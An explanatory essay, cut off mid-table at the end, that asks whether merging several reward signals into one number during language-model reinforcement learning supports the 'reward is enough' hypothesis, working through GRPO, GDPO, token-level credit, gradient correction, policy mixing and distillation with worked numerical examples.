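# Does combining reward signals into one number vindicate "reward is enough"? Judging the argument from language-model training

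## State what the single number is supposed to prove

Developers of chat assistants usually build them in two stages. They first train a large neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of text (pretraining). They then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, graders score them, and the training program changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores seldom measure only one quality. A developer may want answers that are helpful, safe, correct and properly formatted, and may score each quality with a separate reward signal. Before changing the model, the program usually merges these signals into a single number, a step called scalarization.

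The practice of combining reward signals into one number is now used as evidence in an older dispute. "Reward is enough," a 2021 paper by four DeepMind researchers, proposed that maximizing reward is enough to account for intelligence. Critics replied that one number cannot adequately represent several conflicting goals. If every language model that learns from many signals ultimately learns from one number, the critics seem to be wrong. Whether they are depends on which of at least four claims the single number is supposed to prove.

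### One prompt, three responses, one number

Suppose a user asks a chat model which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the model produces three responses. Response A explains the reactions in full, with quantities. Response B names the products to keep apart and explains why. Response C declines to answer. One grader scores helpfulness and another scores safety, both from 0 to 1. With invented figures:

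| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Merged, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Merged, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Mean | | | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Both merged columns are fixed weighted sums, the simplest form of scalarization. The formula multiplies each signal by a constant and adds the results, and the constants stay the same for every prompt and throughout training.

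In this setting the model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, written π(y|x) for response y and prompt x. Training uses scores to shift probability from some responses to others. The scores can come from a simple program, such as one that checks the format. No simple program can check a quality like helpfulness, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons between responses to score new ones.

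A policy-gradient update turns the merged scores into a change in the model. The program compares each score with a baseline, here the mean of the three, and calls the difference the advantage. With equal weights the advantages are −0.05 for A, +0.15 for B and −0.10 for C. The program then moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ (advantage of yᵢ) × ∇ log π(yᵢ|x),

which makes B more likely and the other two less likely. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the advantages become +0.18, +0.14 and −0.32, and the program now pushes hardest toward A, the response with the quantities in it. Each run used exactly one number per response, and the two runs train different models.

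Many training recipes add a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The full objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without some constraint like this, a model can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

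Real recipes can look much like the toy example. For a model trained on Indian languages, *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) gives the reward as the task score, plus 0.3 times a language score, minus 0.3 times a repetition score. The task score is the fraction of the prompt's instructions that the answer satisfies, and the language score is the fraction of the answer's words in the right script. The program combines the scores first, then compares each total with the mean total of the other responses in the group. A malformed or abandoned answer receives −0.25 instead, so the whole rule is not strictly a fixed weighted sum.

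### Two hypotheses that people run together

The older of the two hypotheses is about goals. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can describe any goal as maximizing a single scalar signal, the reward, summed over time and averaged over the possible outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes Sutton's wording and traces it to 2004. For the chat model, the hypothesis implies that whatever balance of helpfulness and safety the developer has in mind, there is a single score that is maximized exactly when the model strikes that balance.

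Researchers disagree about the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three assumptions to relax. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* offers proofs that no scalar Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, can express certain natural tasks, including some multi-objective ones. Bowling and colleagues worked out which conditions a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Four are the classical axioms of expected-utility theory. The preferences must rank every pair of options, must not be circular, must not change when both options are mixed with the same third one, and must treat some gamble between a better and a worse outcome as equal to any outcome ranked between them. Adding a fifth condition, on how preferences behave over time, yields a Markov reward. So the reward hypothesis holds only for some goals, and it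 is useful to ask which conditions a given goal breaks.

The second hypothesis, from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), is that we can explain intelligent abilities by the way they help an agent get as much reward as possible from its environment. The paper's leading example is a squirrel, which has to recognize good nuts, remember where it cached them and bluff rivals about the location in order to keep its hunger down. Perception, memory and social intelligence therefore all arise in the service of one goal. Sutton is a co-author of this paper too, which invites confusion, and a footnote warns that the two hypotheses "should not be confused". The reward hypothesis holds that rewards can represent all goals, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing any one of them.

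Silver and colleagues expect intelligence to be quite robust to the choice of reward. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects, and suggest that in a rich enough world it would have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and perhaps start a pebble company. So how a developer combines helpfulness and safety into one reward hardly matters to their hypothesis. A chat model that became very clever by maximizing a badly chosen mixture would confirm it just as well as one that did so by maximizing the right mixture.

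"Reward is enough" discusses multiple objectives only briefly. It says that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Later, Silver and colleagues list multi-objective learning among the specialised formulations that researchers adopt for particular cases, and add that a solution to the general problem of maximizing cumulative reward will also solve the special cases. People who use language-model training to support the article are in effect citing these two passages, neither of which states its main thesis.

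### The reply: a vector in place of a number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept much of what is said about reward but object to making it scalar. They want a vector reward, a list with one entry per objective, and a separate utility function that determines how the entries trade off. They criticize the "weighted combinations" passage on technical grounds, arguing that a linear weighting cannot reach some of the best available compromises and that some preferences, such as strict priority orderings, have no scalar representation.

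They also argue that a single number makes it harder to adapt when priorities change. An agent that has only ever received the merged number has no record of the parts. If the cleaning-products model had been trained at equal weights, its reward would not have shown that Response A scored 0.9 for helpfulness, and a developer who later wanted the 0.8 and 0.2 mixture would have to train again. An agent that learns from the vector can prepare for several mixtures in advance. Their biological examples are hunger, thirst and pain. They accept that a brain region may well record the value of food and drink in something like a common currency, but argue that the exchange rate shifts with the animal's state. They also find the pebble collector alarming, because it reminds them of a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses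 up every available resource.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that vector reward, not scalar reward, is the general problem. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for n ≥ 1 rewards cover the case n = 1 and others besides. The mathematics is right, but it only partly answers Silver and colleagues, who meant general across goals and environments. An agent that receives a vector of rewards also still has to choose one action. Three of the critics, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, acknowledge in their forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that their preferred method also converts the vector to a scalar, though it does so inside the agent, after the agent has seen the separate rewards.

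The same post contains the bluntest statement of the opposing view. According to the post, Sutton told its authors after a talk they gave in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". This is one side's recollection of a conversation, so it is limited evidence of Sutton's view.

The reply claims less about the abilities themselves than its title suggests. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward suffices for knowledge, learning, imitation and the basic use of language. They do not concede this for the subtler social uses of language or for adapting to new tasks. They allow that an agent with a scalar reward might develop its own mechanisms for handling multiple objectives, as animals did through evolution, but answer that designing those mechanisms directly is more practical. That may be good engineering advice, but it does not refute the claim that reward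 is enough.

### The final-scalarization argument

The argument from language-model training, at its most careful, goes like this:

1. Developers train language models on several reward signals that can conflict.
2. Before each update, the training program turns the signals into one number.
3. The signals affect the update only through that number.
4. The resulting models balance the objectives tolerably well.
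5. So a single scalar reward is sufficient for goals with several objectives.
6. So reward is enough.

The closest view to this in print is one that Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, attribute to "some researchers", with Sutton's hypothesis as its most direct formulation. It holds that a scalar reward is adequate for every task because a multi-objective problem can always be converted into a single-objective one. To do this, one chooses a function that maps the vector of values to a scalar, then constructs an ordinary single-reward problem whose expected return equals that scalar for every policy. This claim concerns decision problems in general and predates chat assistants. The version that points to the merged number in a language-model pipeline seems to have no standard statement or recognized author, and Silver and colleagues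 do not argue that way, so the six steps above are a reconstruction.

People who write about language-model training often draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the need to reduce correctness, format, safety and preference to a weighted sum as a structural limitation of scalar reward. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) calls merging rewards a naive solution that neglects conflicts between them. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the argument of Vamplew and colleagues directly to language models.

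The first three steps should be uncontroversial. Roijers and colleagues, who wrote their survey to defend multi-objective methods, say that somebody or something always collapses the vector to a scalar before a policy goes into use. This may happen only in the user's head, but it "nonetheless occurs". They deny that converting beforehand is always possible, feasible or wise. The weights may be unknown when training starts, for example when a transport planner must trade delay against pollution credits whose price changes daily. People may be unable to name weights, and find it much easier to choose between finished alternatives. Or the weights may be known but the merging rule non-linear, which can make the converted problem very hard to solve. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds the political objection that summing in advance moves the trade-off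 from the people affected to the system's developer. An opponent of scalar reward can accept all of this and still expect every pipeline to end in one number.

### Four claims behind one number

Steps 5 and 6 have to do the work, and "sufficient" is ambiguous in both. It can stand for any of these:

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Update claim | Each training step uses one scalar loss | A step that changes the model with no merging anywhere |
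| Fixed-weights claim | One fixed weighted sum of the signals would give the same trained behaviour | Trained behaviour that no constant weights reproduce |
| Single-function claim | Some one reward function of prompt and response, of whatever form, has the wanted behaviour as its expected-reward maximum | Wanted behaviour that maximizes no such function |
| Abilities claim | Intelligent abilities arise from maximizing reward | Abilities with another origin |

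A loss is the number that training is designed to lower. Of the four claims, steps 1 to 3 establish only the update claim, which is close to unavoidable. A model has one set of parameters, and an update moves that set in one direction, so the program must have settled any conflict between the signals by the time it takes the step. This would be true whether or not Silver and colleagues were right about intelligence, so it is not evidence for or against their view.

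The fixed-weights claim does not follow, because a rule without fixed weights can also produce a single number. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a reward model that scores qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity separately, then merges the scores with a gating network, a component that reads the prompt and sets how much each score counts. The optimizer still receives one scalar per response. Some constant weights might have trained the same model, but the existence of the scalar does not show this. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives reason to doubt it. Its theoretical model covers an agent whose task conflicts with a rule of conduct. If the task has a fixed positive weight, a large enough task reward eventually outweighs the rule, even where humans never reward breaking it. The agents are mathematical idealizations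 and small networks, so the result suggests that this could happen in language models but does not show that it does.

The single-function claim allows far more, since the function may contain thresholds, exceptions and weights that vary by prompt. If the wanted behaviour maximises a fixed weighted sum, the single-function claim is true, because that sum is one such function. But the claim can also be true when no fixed weighted sum works. Critics have a good deal of evidence against fixed weights, and none of it refutes the single-function claim, so a defender of scalar reward who falls back on that claim concedes less than it may appear.

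The abilities claim is independent of the other three, and it is the one the reward-is-enough hypothesis makes. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could become intelligent even if no scalar could represent someone's strict ranking of safety over helpfulness. Conversely, a developer could capture a desired balance perfectly in one score and use it to adjust a model whose knowledge of chemistry and English came almost entirely from pretraining. Combining reward signals into one number therefore doesn't show where abilities come from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows in a controlled setting that what reinforcement learning achieves depends on the base model and the choice of prompts as well as on the reward. Some of the critics' best arguments, about priority orderings and unreachable compromises, thus count against the reward hypothesis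 but do little to weaken the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is the one named in their title.

### How to make any behaviour optimal

The single-function claim is too easy to satisfy. For any model, however bad, we can define a reward that is 1 if the response is what the model would have said and 0 otherwise. The model then earns the highest possible reward on every prompt. For example, a model that insults everyone is optimal under a function that rewards insults.

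For a model that samples its answers the trick needs some care, because such a model gives almost every string some tiny probability. If every response it might give earns 1, then nearly everything earns 1 and every policy is optimal. The KL penalty removes the slack. With the penalty in place, the policy that maximizes the objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now pick any target policy π that spreads its probability over the same responses as the reference model, and set R(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Substituting gives π* = π exactly. The target is the one and only optimum, down to the last decimal of each probability. But the reward that achieved this is merely a record of how much likelier the target makes each response than the reference model did. Nobody could have written it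 down without already having the target.

Bowling and colleagues find the same thing in theory. If preferences over whole histories satisfy the four classical axioms, a utility function u exists, and one can set the reward at each step to the change in u that the step causes. The reward hypothesis then holds "trivially", as they put it. But this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, and may be more than a limited agent or observer can compute. This matters little in single-turn chat training, where the grader sees the whole prompt and response anyway. Proofs about Markov rewards are therefore somewhat less of a concern there, at least until the model works as an agent over many steps.

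Silver and colleagues concede that any behaviour can in principle come from maximizing a reward chosen to induce it, but they intend their hypothesis to be "much stronger". Abilities should arise implicitly, in pursuit of an ordinary goal that nobody designed to produce them. By that standard, a reward for correct grammar that yields correct grammar is no evidence for the hypothesis. A score for helpfulness and safety looks much more like the grammar reward than the pebble reward, because developers designed it to induce helpful and safe answers.

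The single-function claim can still be worth arguing about if it is restricted. The developer must be able to write the function, or train a grader that computes it, before seeing the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and its scores must remain correct on prompts nobody anticipated. Vamplew and colleagues make this point when they say that calling a squirrel a maximizer of "survival" doesn't help someone build the reward. The restricted claim could turn out to be false, so evidence from training can count for or against it.

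A judge of the dispute then has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. Where in training do the signals become one number, and what information is gone by then?
2. Could a fixed weighted sum have replaced the rule that developers actually use, with the same trained behaviour?
3. If the developer ranks one principle strictly above another, does the ranking survive conversion into a number?
4. Can a price stand in for a hard constraint or a refusal, or does a high enough gain elsewhere always buy a violation?
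5. What do published recipes put into the reward, and how much of the finished model's behaviour and ability comes from outside it?
6. When principles conflict in use, do trained models choose as the merged reward would lead one to expect?

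## Find where the signals become one number

A training program can merge several reward signals early, when it has only scores, or late, after it has trained a separate model on each signal. In the table, signal k gives a response the reward rₖ and the advantage Aₖ. The gradient gₖ is the direction in which the program would move the parameters if it used signal k alone. A model trained only on signal k has parameters θₖ and policy πₖ. The remaining letters are weights, and ∝ means "proportional to".

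| What the program merges | Formula | When the signals meet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | R = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ | Before it compares the responses |
| Advantages | A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ | After it has compared them on each signal |
| Gradients | g = c₁g₁ + … + cₙgₙ | After each signal has produced its own direction |
| Parameters | θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ | After n separate training runs |
| Policies | π ∝ π₁^α₁ × … × πₙ^αₙ | When the model writes, or when a new model learns to imitate the n policies |

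If the weights are constant and a program computes advantages only by subtracting a mean, it gets the same result whether it merges rewards, advantages or gradients, because subtracting a mean and taking a gradient are both linear. For example, the gradient of 0.8 × helpfulness + 0.2 × safety is 0.8 times the helpfulness gradient plus 0.2 times the safety gradient. Where the program merges the signals starts to matter when there is a non-linear step between the rewards and the gradient. The most popular methods have such a step because they divide by a standard deviation.

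### Adding first or normalizing first

Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses. The program adds up the rewards of each response to get a total R, and then computes

A = (R − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R).

The standard deviation measures how widely the totals spread. GRPO compares responses with each other, so the developer doesn't need a separate network to predict the baseline, which is much of the method's appeal.

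The division discards information when R is a sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, shows this with a group of two responses and two binary rewards, for example for correctness and format. Suppose one response fails both checks. If the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases.

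| The better response passes | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Both checks | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. With the other common formula, advantages of 0.71 become 1 and those of 1.41 become 2, so the pattern is the same.)

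The last column comes from the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. It normalizes each reward within the group and only then adds the results:

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ), and A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ.

A response that scores higher than the other on both checks gets 0.71 for each, or 1.42 in total. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that adding rewards doesn't make the training updates larger.

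GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction between responses, and one of the paper's own examples fails. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one check and (0, 0, 1) on another, so each passes exactly one. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and Liu and colleagues say GDPO would not. But each response's score on one check is 1 minus its score on the other, so at equal weights the normalized advantages cancel exactly and GDPO also gives zero. The two methods do differ for four responses that score (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The first three have the same total, so GRPO gives each of them +0.5. GDPO gives them +0.37, +0.37 and +0.63, with the largest advantage going to the only response that passed the second check.

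### How much the order matters in practice

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. For tool use, they trained small versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, for 100 steps with two rewards. One was 0 or 1, depending on whether the format was correct. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the model's calls matched reference calls. They averaged five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test. The model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format under GRPO, compared with 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format under GDPO. The gap was smaller for the model with 3 billion parameters, which reached 39.2% accuracy under GRPO and 40.9% under GDPO, with almost equal format scores.

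In mathematics, the rewards conflicted. One was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Before this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.8% on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. GRPO reduced overruns to 10.8% but also lowered accuracy to 23.1%. GDPO reduced overruns further, to 6.5%, and kept accuracy at 29.4%. Two larger models also scored higher on AIME with GDPO than with GRPO, by 2.9 and 2.3 points, though both still scored lower than before training.

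On programming tasks with three rewards, the two methods solved about the same number of problems. On the CodeContests test set, both passed 65.6% of the test cases, but 2.5% of programs crashed or failed to compile under GDPO, compared with 3.9% under GRPO. The paper's claim that GDPO wins "consistently" is slightly too strong, since GRPO scores better in several cells of its tables. The gains are mostly modest and were measured on models of at most 7 billion parameters.

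Another of their experiments bears more directly on the dispute because it uses a fixed weighted sum. Like some developers, they kept GRPO's subtraction of the mean and dropped the division. On tool use, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format on the test. This is only weak evidence against fixed weights, because the experiment added the rewards without adjusting them. The correctness reward spanned six points and the format reward spanned one, so a larger constant on format might have fixed the problem.

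### Normalization sets weights of its own

For a binary reward that the policy passes with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1−p)). Dividing by it multiplies the reward's weight by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 when p = 0.5 and about 10 when p = 0.99. Suppose half of a model's answers to some prompt are correct and 99% are well formatted. If a developer gives both rewards a weight of 1 and trains with GDPO, a point of format counts as much as about five points of correctness on that prompt. The ratio differs between prompts and changes as the model improves.

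GRPO divides the total reward by one number for each prompt, so the relative weights of the signals stay fixed within a prompt. The divisor does change how much each prompt counts, because a prompt whose responses get similar scores has a larger multiplier than one whose scores vary widely.

The factor of 10 applies to very large groups. In a group of 16 responses at p = 0.99, there is about an 85% chance that all of them pass, in which case the group gives no signal. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive a formula for finite groups, which gives multipliers of about 1.9 at p = 0.5 and 3.7 at p = 0.99 for 16 responses. So the distortion in a realistic run is closer to two to one than five to one, which is still a large departure from what the developer wrote down.

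Even the weights that developers write down can have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 for a 7-billion-parameter model and lowered the weight on length. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. They think this is because brevity is easy to learn and the model soon earns the length reward whatever its weight. Their remedy was a gate that gives the length reward only for correct answers.

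### An objective that is not an expected reward

What does a program maximize when it divides by the standard deviation? Davis and Recht answer this for GRPO with one binary reward. Take a very large group, so that its mean is p and its standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Assume that the responses come from the current policy and that each counts as a whole, whatever its length. Leave out the KL penalty, the rescaling across the batch, and clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one step can change a response's probability. The average step is then

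E[(r − p) ∇log π(y|x)] / √(p(1−p)) = ∇p / √(p(1−p)).

The equality holds because the average of r∇log π is ∇p and the average of ∇log π is zero, since probabilities add up to 1. The factor 1/√(p(1−p)) is the derivative of 2·arcsin√p, so each step climbs 2·arcsin√p, whereas plain reward maximization would climb p.

That function yields one number per prompt, but that number isn't an expected reward. An expected reward is Σ π(y|x)R(x,y), which is linear in the probabilities, so raising the pass rate by ten points adds the same amount from any starting point. Under the arcsine objective, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 and going from 89% to 99% adds 0.48, which no fixed R(x,y) can produce.

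Davis and Recht do not think this matters much. If a model is flexible enough to reach p = 1 on every prompt, both objectives have the same maximum, and choosing between them is like the old argument over loss functions for classifiers, where several work about equally well. They are probably right about a single reward, but they don't consider several conflicting rewards, where the maximum can move.

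The same derivation applies to each reward separately under GDPO, so with the same idealizations its objective is the weighted sum of 2·arcsin√pₖ over the rewards. If a prompt has only three possible responses, and each passes a different one of three binary checks, the expected total reward is 1 whatever the policy does. The GDPO objective is about 3.14 for a policy that always gives the same response and about 3.69 for one that picks evenly among the three, so GDPO trains toward an even mixture. Expected reward can never have a mixture as its only maximum, because it is linear in the policy's probabilities and some single response therefore scores at least as high. With a KL penalty, there is a reward function whose optimum is this mixture, as there is for practically any policy, but it has to be derived from the mixture itself.

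Some reward signals aren't fixed functions of the response even before anyone combines them. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) train models on mathematics without an answer key. One of their rewards is the share of the group's answers that agree with the one being scored. In a group of seven, the same solution could earn 6/7 or 1/7, depending on the model's other answers. Their other reward measures the model's confidence in its own words, so it changes whenever the parameters do. When they added the two raw scores before normalizing, the confidence reward outweighed the agreement reward in the gradient by about ten to one, so they switched to normalizing each separately. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) likewise sets a length penalty by comparing each correct answer with the other correct answers in its group.

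### One response, many numbers

GRPO and GDPO both end with one advantage per response and apply it to every token in that response. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, object that a check usually concerns only a few of those tokens. If a database query is correctly formatted but contains the wrong comparison sign, only the sign should be penalized.

Their method, MRTPO, finds the relevant tokens by replaying the response. The model reads its own finished response twice, once with all the information that the checks use added to the prompt (a reference query, say, or an error message) and once with the information for one check left out. Where its predictions for the next token differ most between the two readings, the token is most relevant to that check. The program then gives token t the advantage

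Aₜ = Σₖ Aₖ × (0.5 + 0.5 × relevance of token t to check k, relative to the average token),

apart from a rescaling across the batch. Each check's multipliers average to 1 over the response, so the method moves credit around without adding any.

Suppose the query earns +1 for format and −1 for execution. GDPO adds these to zero, so the model learns nothing from the response. Under MRTPO, a formatting tag that is three times as relevant as average to the format check, and irrelevant to execution, gets 2 − 0.5 = +1.5. A wrong comparison sign with the opposite relevances gets −1.5. The response's overall score is still zero, but training makes the tag more likely and the sign less likely. The final-scalarization argument assumes that the signals affect an update only through one number. If that number is a score for the response, the assumption is false here.

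Zhai and colleagues report that MRTPO had the best average results on all three of their tasks. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.2% accuracy with MRTPO and 71.6% with GDPO. Shuffling the token weights within each response lowered accuracy to 71.0%, which is good evidence that the placement of the credit mattered. On tool use, MRTPO ended close to GDPO but reached that level much faster. After ten steps, 97% of its test responses had the required format, compared with 2% under GDPO. The method doesn't help with rewards for properties like overall length, because no particular tokens are relevant to them.

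### Merging directions

Two signals can require opposing changes to a model. For example, a model with two parameters might be trained on two losses, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The weighted sum of the gradients is (0.6, 0.2). Stepping against it lowers the first loss but raises the second, because its dot product with g₂ is −0.4. Some directions would lower both losses, but these constant weights don't produce one.

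*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such directions with a method called RACO. RACO learns directly from pairs of responses that people have ranked, so it has no reward scores to merge. For each objective, it computes a loss that falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response. It starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction toward whichever objective the step would serve worst. A cap on the correction weights keeps a minor objective from taking over. In the invented example, with the correction set to half the length of the weighted gradient, the result is about (0.38, 0.42), which lowers both losses. This step in effect uses weights of 0.8 and 0.42, and the next will use others.

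One of their tests used summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the objectives. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 training pairs. When the objectives had unequal weights, the usual weighted loss generally improved the favoured one at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. In another test, which trained models to be helpful and harmless, GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers better in most comparisons, though some win rates fell below 50%.

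Chen and colleagues also prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, any point where RACO settles is a critical point of the ordinary loss with the original constant weights, meaning a point where that loss has no slope. The corrections change the path the model takes during training and, if there are several critical points, can change which one it reaches. So step-to-step changes in a program's weights don't refute the fixed-weights claim.

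### Merging finished models

A developer can also train one model per signal and average their parameters, θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ. Zhai and colleagues list this among the early approaches to multiple objectives, citing the 2023 paper *Rewarded soups*. Each training step uses only one signal, so the program never combines the signals into one number. The developer applies the weights λ after training and can change them without retraining.

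Averaging parameters can still give the same result as maximizing a fixed weighted sum. If every objective falls off quadratically from its own optimum θₖ, with the same curvature, then the averaged parameters exactly maximize the sum with weights λₖ. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, if at all, and there is less reason to expect them to when the separate runs have drifted further apart.

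*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which combines rewards at the level of behaviour. PRISM trains one policy per reward, plus a negative policy that learns what failure on any of the rewards looks like. To save memory, a single network serves as all of these policies, and a learned prefix selects which one it acts as. At each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities), with one weight per reward, and subtracts the negative policy's logits. Users can change the weights after training. In a tool-use test with rewards for correctness, format and length, raising any one reward's weight to 0.55 gave the best result on that measure.

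The title suggests an alternative to mixing rewards, but the derivation in the paper starts from a mixture of them. Liang and colleagues write down a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a shared penalty for failure and a KL penalty, and show that its optimum factors into the separate policies. So in theory PRISM reaches the optimum of a scalar objective by another route. (The factoring is exact for whole responses and approximate when the program mixes token by token.)

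The way the signals were combined affected the results, at least for the weakest model. On science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.7 overall with PRISM and 45.0 with GDPO, the best alternative. Most of that gap came from formatting. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of PRISM's answers had the required format, compared with at most 28% for any other method, while its accuracy was 33.0%, compared with at most 30.8%. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, PRISM's overall lead was only 0.6 points.

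Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, is another way to combine finished policies. With several teachers, each trained on its own reward, the result depends on how the program measures the mismatch between student and teacher. If the student writes its own responses and is penalized for diverging from each teacher, training minimizes Σ wₖ KL(π‖πₖ), and the best student is the product of the teachers' policies, each raised to the power of its weight. If the student instead copies responses that the teachers write, training minimizes Σ wₖ KL(πₖ‖π), and the best student is the weighted average of their policies.

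The difference is large. Return to the three replies about cleaning products, where A gives everything including quantities, B names the products to keep apart and C declines. Let one teacher be the KL-penalized optimum for helpfulness and the other the optimum for safety, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that finds all three equally likely. The helpfulness teacher gives A 88% of the time, and the safety teacher gives C 73% of the time. With equal weights, the two kinds of student behave as follows:

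| Response | Product of the teachers | Average of the teachers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 44% |
| B | 82% | 19% |
| C | 7% | 37% |

Multiplying the policies gives the same result as training on the fixed weighted sum of the rewards, because exp(r₁/β) and exp(r₂/β), each raised to the power 0.5, multiply to exp((0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂)/β). Averaging the policies instead usually gives either the full recipe or a refusal, and seldom the compromise that both teachers rate well.

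### One loss without one reward

The update claim holds almost by definition, even for these methods. If a step adds a vector d to the parameters θ, then d is the gradient of the function d·θ, so we can always describe the step as following a single scalar objective. This includes steps along RACO's corrected directions.

A single loss can also include terms that aren't rewards. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model that fills in several tokens at once, with one reward for accuracy and one for speed. The method normalizes the two rewards separately, as GDPO does, and then adds an ordinary imitation-learning term that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without this term, the model's accuracy drifted downward during training.

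Anyone who claims that a model learned from a single reward should be able to write that reward as a function R(x,y) of the prompt and the response. For GRPO without the division, R is just the weighted sum. With GDPO, the value of a correct answer also depends on how often the model currently gets that prompt right, and with Joarder and colleagues' voting reward it depends on the other answers in the group. Both methods produce one number at every step, but no single reward function of the prompt and response determines it.

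## Test whether fixed weights could replace the actual rule

The fixed-weights claim is about trained behaviour, but nobody can retrain a chat model under every possible set of constants. An easier test is to check by arithmetic whether any constants give a weighted sum that ranks the responses to every prompt in the same order as the rule a developer actually uses. The claim stands if such constants exist, but it fails for that rule if the rule orders even one set of responses in a way that no constants can match.

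With a KL penalty, training to the optimum multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that increases with its reward. So if the rule and the weighted sum rank two responses in opposite orders, their optima must differ. The optima can also differ when the orders agree, because the probabilities depend on the gaps between rewards too. Fixed weights can therefore pass this test without reproducing the rule's optimum.

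### Three answers and a dent

Suppose a user asks a question with a dangerous side, and the model can answer in three ways. Full compliance scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. A refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A partial answer that leaves out the riskiest details scores 0.4 on both.

Give helpfulness the weight w and safety the weight 1 − w. Compliance then scores w, the refusal scores 1 − w, and the partial answer scores 0.4 whatever w is. Since w and 1 − w cannot both be below 0.5, one of the other two answers always beats the partial one. Weights that add up to some other positive number don't help, because scaling both by the same factor leaves the order alone. (Two negative weights would pick the partial answer, but they would also rank a useless and dangerous answer above all three.)

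Other rules pick it easily:

| Answer | Helpfulness, safety | Sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | Product | Worst shortfall from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
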